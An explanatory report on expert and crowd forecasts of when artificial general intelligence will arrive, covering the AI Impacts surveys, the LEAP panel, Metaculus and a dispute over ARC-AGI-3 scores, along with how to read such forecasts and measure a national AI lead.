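# When experts expect artificial general intelligence, and whether the United States or China leads in AI

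## What is being forecast, and what does it mean to lead in AI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Researchers, forecasters and AI companies have predicted dates for its arrival ranging from this year to the next century. People also disagree about whether the United States or China is ahead in building and using advanced AI. Both disagreements exist partly because people use different tests for AGI and different measures of who leads.

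A model is a program whose behavior comes from training on large amounts of data, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. ChatGPT, for example, runs on models made by the American company OpenAI. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. That group changes every few months, so any statement about "the best model" needs a date.

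### The milestones behind the dates

The main forecasts concern six milestones. Two of these, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor, come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong records in scored forecasting tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets out the LEAP organizers' test for AGI.

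Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, has a question on "weakly general" AI and a more demanding one, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The article *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists the criteria for the weaker version. The sixth milestone, the automated coder, comes from the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

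| Milestone | Forecast | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus | A system passes a Turing test, in which judges try to tell machine from human; scores 90% on questions that need everyday knowledge; reaches the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics from images of the pages; and explores all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play |
| Automated coder | AI Futures Project | AI does all the coding work of an AGI project in place of its human coders |
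| General AI | Metaculus | A system passes a long, adversarial Turing test, answers questions across expert fields, solves programming problems and has general robotic skills |
| AGI | Forecasting Research Institute (LEAP) | A commercial system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor |
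| HLMI | AI Impacts | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Full automation of labor | AI Impacts | For any occupation, machines could be built that do the work better and more cheaply than people |

Weakly general AI is the easiest milestone to reach, since an ordinary college-educated person could pass all four of its tests. An automated coder has to do all of just one kind of work. As of AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the test for an automated coder was whether an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Read literally, this is a lower bar than replacing the engineers without loss, because a company could make that choice while they were still useful. The same group uses a separate milestone, much closer to the usual sense of AGI, for AI that at least equals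 top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours argues in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that Metaculus's definition of general AI is both too strict and too loose. Robotics lags behind other abilities, so AI could still fail the robotics criterion long after it can do remote office work. But the criteria don't cover long projects or new scientific ideas, and a model could meet them all without being able to do most remote jobs.

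LEAP's definition excludes physical work but sets a strict standard for the rest. A system would not qualify if the best tenth of practitioners in even one office profession still outperformed it, or if it did everything at six times the human cost. The human standard is fixed at its 2025 level, so it does not rise if professionals improve with AI assistance. A footnote to the same publication gives a different version, in which AI outperforms top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This version sets a higher human standard but is less precise about the range of work the AI must cover.

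HLMI again includes physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people. In one respect it is easier to meet than LEAP's AGI, because AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption, so the machine doesn't have to be on sale.

Full automation of labor should be no harder to achieve than HLMI, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks and HLMI already covers every task. Yet the researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation of labor a 50% chance only by 2116. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have pictured jobs that people would keep for other reasons, such as the priesthood, or may not have thought carefully about the question. Separate groups answered the two questions, so nobody had to reconcile the dates. The 69-year difference is better evidence of how much wording affects answers than of how long the last occupations would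 take to automate.

### Has AGI already arrived?

By the weakest definition, AGI has nearly arrived. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of Metaculus's four criteria for "weakly general" AI as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). The remaining criterion was playing a 1980s Atari game. This is one observer's count, and its weakest point is the Turing test, which *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues is the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one.

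OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further when the company released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. He told reporters that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term" but also suggested it was "sort of" here (Information Age, *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*).

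OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI does not formally claim in the launch materials to have met this definition. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* points out that the materials also lack a score on GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of economically valuable work. The nearest substitutes in the announcement are Astra's scores of 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows. These scores come without human scores for comparison, so they cannot show whether Astra outperforms people at most paid work.

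Much of the public argument was instead about ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player must explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. People can solve all of the games, but frontier models had scored close to zero earlier in 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

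ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, published two scores for Astra in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. They differ in the harness, the software around a model that controls what it can remember and use:

- With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 62.7%, at a cost of about $26,000.
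- With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condensed long histories. It scored 99.9%, at a cost of about $19,000.

Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none". In another run with the adapter, it needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels.

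OpenAI claimed in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", and compared its score of 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A footnote disclosed that OpenAI had used its own harness for Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is therefore between Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large gain.

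OpenAI had argued in July that the official setup understated Sol's performance by discarding reasoning that the model would normally keep for users of OpenAI's products (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). ARC Prize replied that a single setup without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as inaccessible to rival developers, but The Next Web reports that it relies on documented features open to any developer. Other companies' models can also gain a lot from a harness. The Next Web reports that one from Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

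The adapter result is evidence of what a customer could get from Astra with the right software around it, while the Standard result is the one to use for comparing models. Neither score is grounds for declaring AGI. ARC Prize holds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, which Astra did not do. When it launched the benchmark, it also said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world often has neither. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but added that it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

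### How to read a forecast

A forecast of AGI is a spread of probability over many years, and the year in a headline is usually the median, the date by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived. The lower and upper quartiles are the dates for 25% and 75%. In August 2025, Metaculus users put the lower quartile for general AI at November 2027, the median at July 2032 and the upper quartile at December 2041. They gave 1.4% to dates after 2199. Half of the probability lay within a 14-year window, so arrival in 2029 or 2040 would not have been surprising under that forecast.

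A forecast's range usually extends further after the median than before it, because progress can stall for decades but the milestone cannot arrive before today. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave full automation of coding a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% only by 2085. His median was five years after his 10% date but more than fifty years before his 90% date. He has since moved the forecast earlier.

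A group forecast combines many people's answers into one. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each researcher's answers and then averaged the curves. Its 2047 forecast is the year when the average curve reaches 50%, which may not be a year that any researcher gave.

Some forecasts are also conditional, meaning they give a date assuming that the event happens. LEAP's expert median of 2050 is one example. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked how likely it is that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80%. It then asked when this would happen, assuming it does. The experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

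To get the overall chance by a given year, multiply the two probabilities:

- by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

By this calculation, the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s, several years after the published median. The result is rough because it combines medians from separate questions. It still shows why LEAP's 2050 and Metaculus's 2032 answer different questions, which differ in their definition of AGI, their condition, and who has to agree that the event has occurred.

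### What a national lead can mean

The meaning of "ahead in AI" varies just as much. Straight Arrow News' *The US is winning the AI race* lists five things that researchers compare: model performance, access to chips, talent, investment, and adoption across the economy. It ranks the United States first in models, chips and investment, but says China builds power plants faster and is further along in bringing AI into factories.

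Leading in AI most often means having the single best model. One company can give its country that lead, and one release can change who holds it. Counting strong models instead measures a country's depth, which matters if its top company falls behind or restricts access. In the week of Astra's launch, Anthropic, Meta and Google also announced updates to their leading models, as Fried noted, so the American position did not rest on OpenAI alone.

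A country with slightly weaker models could still gain more from AI if its firms or armed forces adopt it faster, although outsiders can observe much less of what armed forces do. Chips, electricity, money and skilled people are inputs that mainly affect who will be ahead later, and a country can have more of them and still use them badly.

Even for each country's best model alone, the gap can be stated in points or in months. The gap in points is the leader's score minus the follower's on the same benchmark, and the gap in months is how long ago the leader first reached the follower's current score. Suppose the leading country scores 150 on some index and gains 15 points a year, while the other scores 140. The gap is ten points, or eight months. If the leader had been gaining 30 points a year, the same ten points would be four months.

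A gap in benchmark points can overstate or understate a lead. When Astra came out, a rival at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol would have been 55 points behind on ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, but only one generation of OpenAI's models behind. By contrast, two countries that both score 99% look level, even if one got there a year earlier and has moved on to things the benchmark does not cover.

Measuring a lead in months also has a weakness, because outsiders usually calculate the gap from public release dates. This leaves out unreleased systems such as GPT-6.1 Astra, whose planned rollout OpenAI abandoned over safety concerns, according to Live Science. A month also represents more progress when models improve faster, so a six-month lag at twice the pace means twice as large a difference in what the two countries' models can do.

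## What do surveys of AI researchers say?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the longest-running survey of AI researchers, gives a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist by 2042, based on answers from December 2024. HLMI means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016, the answers to the same question gave 2061. Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has run the survey four times with almost identical questions, so it is a good record of how researchers' expectations have changed. However, the year 2042 is calculated from the answers, and it depends on choices that the respondents never saw.

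### How three answers become one year

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues to take its surveys. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were the NeurIPS and ICML conferences, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). In 2023 AI Impacts added the ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI conferences and the journal JMLR, and wrote to every author whose contact details it could find, around 20,000 people. Responding to common criticisms of the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace explains that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about AI's dangers would have no special reason to take part. AI Impacts also paid respondents and sent many reminders so that the results would not reflect only the views of enthusiasts.

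Each respondent sees a random selection of the questions. In 2023, 1,714 of the 2,778 respondents answered the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They had to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Their forecasts therefore exclude the possibility of a war or a long halt to AI research, and allowing for one would make the predicted date later.

AI Impacts asks the question in two ways and gives each person only one of them:

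- Fixed probabilities: in how many years will the chance of HLMI reach 10%, 50% and 90%?
- Fixed years: what is the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years?

AI Impacts found in its early surveys that answers shift with this kind of framing, even though a perfectly consistent person would express the same beliefs under either version. It has kept all the versions since.

Either way, each person gives three answers. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to them, a curve that gives a probability for every future year and whose shape depends on two adjustable numbers. It then averages everyone's curves and finds the year at which the average reaches 50%.

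Take three invented respondents, who answer in years from now:

| Respondent | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1.5 | 10 | 33 |
| Ben | 3 | 20 | 66 |
| Cleo | 15 | 100 | 332 |

These answers fit gamma curves almost exactly. Each person's chance of HLMI within *t* years is 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the number of years until that person's 50% date. For example, Ben's chance within 40 years is 1 − 2^(−2), or 75%. If he had been asked the fixed-years question, he would have answered 29%, 50% and 75%, and AI Impacts would have drawn the same curve for him.

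After 23 years, Ada's curve stands at 80%, Ben's at 55% and Cleo's at 15%. The average is 50%, so the group's forecast is 23 years. Other ways of combining the same answers give other results, and they react very differently if Cleo becomes more sceptical and moves her 50% date from 100 years to 1,000:

| Rule | Result if Cleo says 100 years | Result if Cleo says 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Average the curves, then read off 50% | 23 years | 28 years |
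| Take the middle person's 50% date | 20 years | 20 years |
| Average the three 50% dates | 43 years | 343 years |

When dates are averaged, one extreme answer can dominate the average. Averaging the curves limits Cleo's influence, because the lowest probability she can give any year is zero. She still strongly affects the late end of the curve. With her original answers, the group's curve reaches 90% only after about 175 years, although Ada and Ben both reached 90% within 66 years.

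The real 2023 curve began much like this invented one. It reached 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, roughly 3 and 23 years after the survey.

Real answers rarely fit a curve so neatly. Adamczewski (2024) reanalyzed the data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and pointed out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgment calls. A curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points, so the analyst has to decide which misses matter most. The choice of curve also matters a great deal when a respondent's answers stop short of 50%. For example, a respondent might give HLMI a 5% chance within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 20% within 40. A gamma curve that comes within one percentage point of all three answers reaches 50% after about 124 years. A lognormal curve, another standard choice, fits just as closely but reaches 50% after about 171 years,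 and the respondent's answers give no reason to prefer either date.

### The forecast has moved earlier

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey, gives the date from each round. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which presents the 2024 results, gives the sample sizes.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | Years away at the time |
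|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

AI Impacts gave the 2022 date as 2060 when it published the 2023 survey, a difference too small to matter. Other researchers ran a follow-up in 2019, but they reworded many questions and changed the definition of HLMI, so AI Impacts does not treat most of their data as comparable.

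The date moved by only two years in the six years to 2022, then by twelve years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. Researchers may have changed their minds after seeing what the new models could do, but AI Impacts also expanded from two venues to six in this period, so part of the jump could reflect the views of the newly invited people. The next change, five years between October 2023 and December 2024, is easier to interpret because invitations again went to authors from the same six venues.

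The average also conceals wide disagreement. AI Impacts noted in its summary of the 2023 results that individuals "disagreed a lot".

### Why would jobs take 56 years longer than tasks?

The question about full automation of labor, which concerns whole occupations instead of tasks, again produced a much later date than the HLMI question. According to Portfolio, the chance of full automation reaches 50% in 2098 in the December 2024 answers, 56 years later than for HLMI. The gap was 105 years in 2022 (2059 for HLMI and 2164 for full automation) and 69 years in 2023.

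AI Impacts assigns people to the two questions at random, so the gap must come mainly from the questions, not from who answered them. According to Portfolio, even AI Impacts is unsure why the two produce such different answers, but it thinks differences in definition and in how it asks the questions may contribute.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasting methods, offers a different explanation, that full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". This would account for a delay, because firms take time to adopt new machines. But the definition only requires that the machines could be built, so the explanation works only if many respondents answered a different question from the one they were asked. That is quite possible. Someone who imagines the last surgeon or judge losing their job may also imagine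 the laws and public resistance that would delay it. A question about "tasks" doesn't require thinking about those obstacles, and may bring to mind short pieces of work with a clear result.

In the 2023 figures, the two curves reached 10% only ten years apart, in 2027 and 2037, but reached 50% 69 years apart. The disagreement therefore lies mostly in the later part of the curves, where respondents who think full automation is very far off have the most influence. Distant dates also depend most on the type of curve, as in the example where two good fits gave 124 and 171 years, so some of the gap may come from the curve fitting rather than from the respondents' beliefs.

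Adamczewski combined the 2023 answers about tasks and occupations, which gave a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. AI Impacts' curve for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) alone reached 50% by 2047. The combined range is so wide that it rules out very little, but it is the safer summary of what researchers thought in 2023 because it doesn't depend on choosing the wording that gives the earlier date.

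The 56-year gap is about three times the 19 years by which the HLMI date moved between 2016 and 2024. The trend is better evidence than either date, because the questions' wording stayed almost the same and both dates moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024.

### Who answered?

For the latest survey, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the six venues in 2023. Portfolio reports that 2,052 people (10%) responded. After removing those it had invited by mistake, AI Impacts analyzed the answers of 1,580.

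The 2023 survey had a response rate of 15%, which some readers thought was too low. One reader, replying to Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), argued that many AI researchers may not have opened the survey because they aren't very concerned about AI's risks, and that they would probably have answered differently. AI Impacts responds in its FAQ by comparing the rate with those of other surveys. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Another large survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues (2025), had a response rate of 4%.

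By that standard, 10% is an ordinary response rate for a mailing of this size. The sample could still be biased if the people who didn't respond think differently, and AI Impacts has better evidence against such bias in its extinction result than in its dates. In 2023, the median probability given to human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was 5% both in the whole sample and among respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines, so people with a special interest in AI risk did not produce that result. The FAQ describes no equivalent test for the HLMI date.

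AI Impacts looked up details of people who had not responded to its 2023 survey and found that those who did their undergraduate degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as invitees in general. Respondents with Asian undergraduate degrees expected HLMI earlier than others, so correcting for their lower response rate would move the forecast earlier, whereas critics of the survey usually suspect a correction would move it later. Women were about 66% as likely to respond as invitees in general, but they made up only around a tenth of the people invited, so their lower response rate can't have changed the average much.

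Few respondents work at the companies that build frontier models. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, thinks such researchers are probably underrepresented because their employers now publish less at the venues where it finds people to survey. They are the people most likely to have used unreleased models, so the survey misses some of the best-informed opinions. But they also have careers, and often shares, that depend on rapid progress, so it isn't obvious that including more of them would make the forecast more accurate.

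The answers were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026, the month OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The respondents hadn't seen that model or any other from the previous year and a half. Before September 2026, the most recent published results were based on even older answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published in April 2026, cites 2047 as the result of the most recent large expert survey, although researchers had given the answers behind the 2042 date 16 months earlier. Given how far the date moved between the last two surveys, a survey today might well produce a year earlier than 2042, but we can't tell from the 2024 answers how much earlier.

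Grace sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates. She still thinks they are worth collecting, because governments have to guess at a technology's effects when they decide whether to regulate it or speed it up. She would rather have the stated guesses of many well-informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. This is a good argument for surveying researchers, but it doesn't support treating 2042 as a deadline.

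### A newer poll with an easier question

A much smaller poll gives a more recent view. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between October 1 and 9, 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the results, gives these answers about when AGI will arrive:

- 22.3% thought that it already exists.
- 24.3% expected it within two years.
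- 19.4% expected it in three to five years.
- 3.9% thought that it is impossible.

Two-thirds of the researchers therefore thought that AGI already exists or will within five years. The median answer was three to five years, or about 2029 to 2031, which is more than a decade earlier than the 2042 date from AI Impacts.

Much of this difference probably comes from the definitions. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. HLMI is a much stricter standard because it covers every task. A researcher could reasonably believe that AGI in Cybernews's sense exists today and that HLMI is twenty years away.

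Cybernews also asked its respondents to choose a time period, while AI Impacts asked its respondents to spread their probability over many years. Someone who thinks AGI will most likely arrive within five years, but sees a real chance of a very long delay, counts in the Cybernews poll only as a vote for five years. In an AI Impacts survey, the same person's doubts would push the average date back. The two groups also answered 22 months apart, so the poll can't show how much researchers have changed their minds.

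The sample is also small, and the 22.3% who said that AGI exists are only 23 people. Even if Cybernews had drawn its respondents at random from all AI researchers, the true share could easily be anywhere from 14% to 30%. Cybernews also had a looser entry requirement than AI Impacts, since researchers could qualify by contributing to a preprint, a paper released before peer review.

Cybernews also asked what it would take to reach AGI. Of the respondents, 52.4% said a fundamental breakthrough is necessary, 19.4% thought current methods are enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% see a need for a breakthrough to reach superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human experts across many fields.

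These answers are hard to reconcile with the dates people gave for AGI. If all 103 people answered both questions, at least 19 think that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough but also that it is already here or will be within five years. Most of those 19 may expect the breakthrough soon. But 23 people said that AGI already exists and only 20 said that current methods are enough to reach it, so at least three believe that AGI has arrived without being sure that today's methods can produce it.

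## What do forecasting panels and platforms say?

Forecasting panels and platforms give dates for AGI from the early 2030s to the middle of the century. They let the same people update their forecasts over time and reward accurate forecasts, whereas AI Impacts writes to a new list of authors for each survey. The experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) give a median date of 2050 if AGI arrives this century, while Metaculus users gave 2033 in February 2026.

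### How LEAP works

The Forecasting Research Institute started LEAP in June 2025. About once a month, it sends the panel five or six questions. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that they wanted experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. They listed computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy specialists. Of the 4,013 people on these lists, 280 (about 7%) completed at least one survey. Including people from other sources, such as colleagues recommended by invitees, 339 experts took part in the first three waves. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

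Because so few people accepted, the results could depend on who they were. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many work on risks from AI, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of those invited. Staff of the top AI labs made up 8% of respondents but 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers so that the sample matched the invitees on these and other characteristics, and the results of the first three waves barely changed. However, weighting can't correct for unrecorded differences, such as interest in the subject.

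Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accuracy. The institute awards the prizes using a proper scoring rule, under which people score best on average by stating what they really believe. One such rule penalizes the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event has an 80% chance and says so has an expected penalty of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. Exaggerating to 100% raises the expected penalty to 0.20.

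The Forecasting Research Institute resolves many questions with outside data, and a question's exact wording can exclude events that seem to qualify. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

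AGI has no agreed test, so for that question panelists forecast when more than half of them will agree that it exists. The institute can score such a forecast even if people never agree on what AGI is, but a careful forecaster has to predict the other panelists' opinions as well as the technology. Someone who expects a qualifying system in 2045, and thinks sceptical colleagues will take five years to accept it, should answer 2050. The method also requires the panel to still be running when the time comes.

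### When does the panel expect AGI?

The AGI forecast comes from Wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The superforecasters and the experts both gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The superforecasters' median year was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts'.

The overall chance of 40% by 2050, which comes from multiplying the experts' 80% by 50%, would be exact for one person who gave those two answers. It is not exact for a panel, because the middle person on one question may not be the middle person on the other. Take three invented panelists:

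| Panelist | Chance of agreement before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if it happens | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| Emil | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Fay | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 25% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median overall chance is 25%. If Dana had said 50% in the second column, Emil 80% and Fay 30%, both medians would be the same and the median overall chance would be 48%. Multiplying the medians gives the right answer when the experts who think AGI is likelier also expect it sooner, because the same expert is then in the middle on both questions and on the overall chance. That pattern seems plausible, so 40% is a reasonable estimate for the real panel. Multiplying each expert's own two answers before taking the median would give the exact figure.

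The experts' 25% and 75% dates, 2039 and 2065, also understate how widely the panel's views vary. By LEAP's usual method, each is the median of the dates individual experts gave, so the range between them reflects a typical expert's uncertainty and leaves out disagreement between experts. Murphy and colleagues found that this disagreement made up about half of the total variation in LEAP's first three waves. If the same holds for AGI, the spread of the whole panel's views is roughly 1.4 times as wide as the typical expert's.

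The median expert in Wave 8 also gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI model will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. The experts therefore expect around twenty years to pass between AI that can usually do a day's programming and AI that outperforms the best professionals in every office occupation, which helps to explain the late date.

The institute has published only one set of AGI dates, so the best evidence of how the panel's views are changing comes from a question about AI's impact by 2040. Panelists answered it in mid-2025 and again in Wave 8, using a scale on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. For most people the change was small, with 74% staying within one level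 of their first answer. Wave 9, in May and June 2026, was about risks, and its published highlights include no new AGI date.

### The "23% chance" of rapid progress

One of LEAP's best-known early results was wrong as first published. In the first wave, the institute described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance and the "slow" one 28%.

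The institute had instead asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for reality. The pseudonymous writer titotal showed in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that an expert's answer to this question can be far from the probability they give to rapid progress.

Suppose an expert thinks that 85% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and that 20% will choose it if progress is not. If she gives rapid progress a 23% chance, she should expect about 35% of the panel to choose it (0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%). If she instead predicts that 23% of the panel will choose it, she must think that rapid progress has only about a 5% chance. Her prediction about the panel equals her own probability of rapid progress only under special assumptions, for example that the panel will be unanimous and correct.

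Nobody can reliably convert the published answers back into probabilities, because some panelists probably misread the question. The description of the scenarios was three and a half pages long, and titotal reports that one superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading the question.

The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended asking experts to predict the panel's vote, saying that it can score those predictions, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, added that the problem didn't greatly affect the main findings, which rest on many other questions. Karger's point is fair, and titotal agrees that the error doesn't invalidate the rest of the report. But readers can learn little from the corrected figure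 about how likely the experts think rapid progress is. titotal proposes asking each expert first for their own probability, and then for a prediction of the panel's vote that the institute can score.

The AGI question in Wave 8 is less affected by this problem because it asked for the probability that a majority will agree. But the answers still mix respondents' beliefs about AI with their beliefs about the panel.

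In a comment on titotal's article, Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also objected that even the "slow" scenario assumes a lot of progress by 2030, including household robots that can load and unload a dishwasher. Anyone who expects less has no option to choose, and calling this future slow may lead people to expect more. The objection is stronger for robots than for software. In the slow scenario, AI handles about half of all freelance programming jobs that take eight hours, and according to the Forecasting Research Institute, an Anthropic model could already complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by May 2026.

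Good Judgment, the company through which LEAP recruited its superforecasters, made a similar complaint about a later wave. It argued in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's blog post on Wave 5 had lost the nuance of the full report. The dispute was over when AI will outperform superforecasters, so Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer.

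### Metaculus

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus. On a question about a date, each user spreads probability over the possible years and can change the forecast at any time. Metaculus combines current forecasts into one curve, giving more weight to recent ones. The curve can therefore move because users change their minds or because different users are active.

Nearly 2,000 people have answered the question about general AI, the more demanding of the site's two AGI questions. The table shows the question's past forecasts, most of them from 80,000 Hours, along with the August 2025 forecast.

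| Date of forecast | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | Years to the 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | about 2070 | 50 |
| Early 2025 | 2027 | 2031 | 6 |
| August 2025 | November 2027 | July 2032 | 7 |
| February 2026 | 2029 | 2033 | 7 |

The median forecast moved earlier by about forty years between 2020 and early 2025, then later by two years over the following year. AI models improved throughout that year, but a forecast should move earlier only if progress is faster than the forecasters expected. Users who gave a 25% chance to 2027 were already expecting very fast progress.

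Part of the delay also follows automatically from AGI not having arrived. Suppose that users in early 2025 had put 8% of their probability on the next twelve months. Once those months passed without AGI, the new median would fall halfway through the remaining 92%, where the old cumulative probability reached 54%. Near the median, that probability was rising by roughly four or five percentage points a year, so this alone would make the median almost a year later. The other year or so reflects a real change in the forecast. One possible reason is that better language models do little to satisfy the question's robotics requirement.

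### Why the groups disagree

Three groups have made forecasts using Metaculus's definition of general AI, which makes it easier to see how much the forecasts depend on who makes them. In 2022, 33 superforecasters in a tournament about existential risk gave a 25% chance of general AI by about 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters with an exceptional record and much more knowledge of AI, gave about 28% by 2030. In February 2026, Metaculus users gave 25% by 2029.

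The two groups of superforecasters differ by almost two decades for at least two reasons. First, ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, and Samotsvety's dates became considerably earlier from 2022 to 2023. Second, Samotsvety's members chose to study AI closely, and 80,000 Hours points out that such people are more likely to think AI is a big deal in the first place. Their agreement with other forecasters is weaker evidence than it seems, because the groups overlap. For example, Eli Lifland is a leader of Samotsvety and also makes forecasts for the AI Futures Project.

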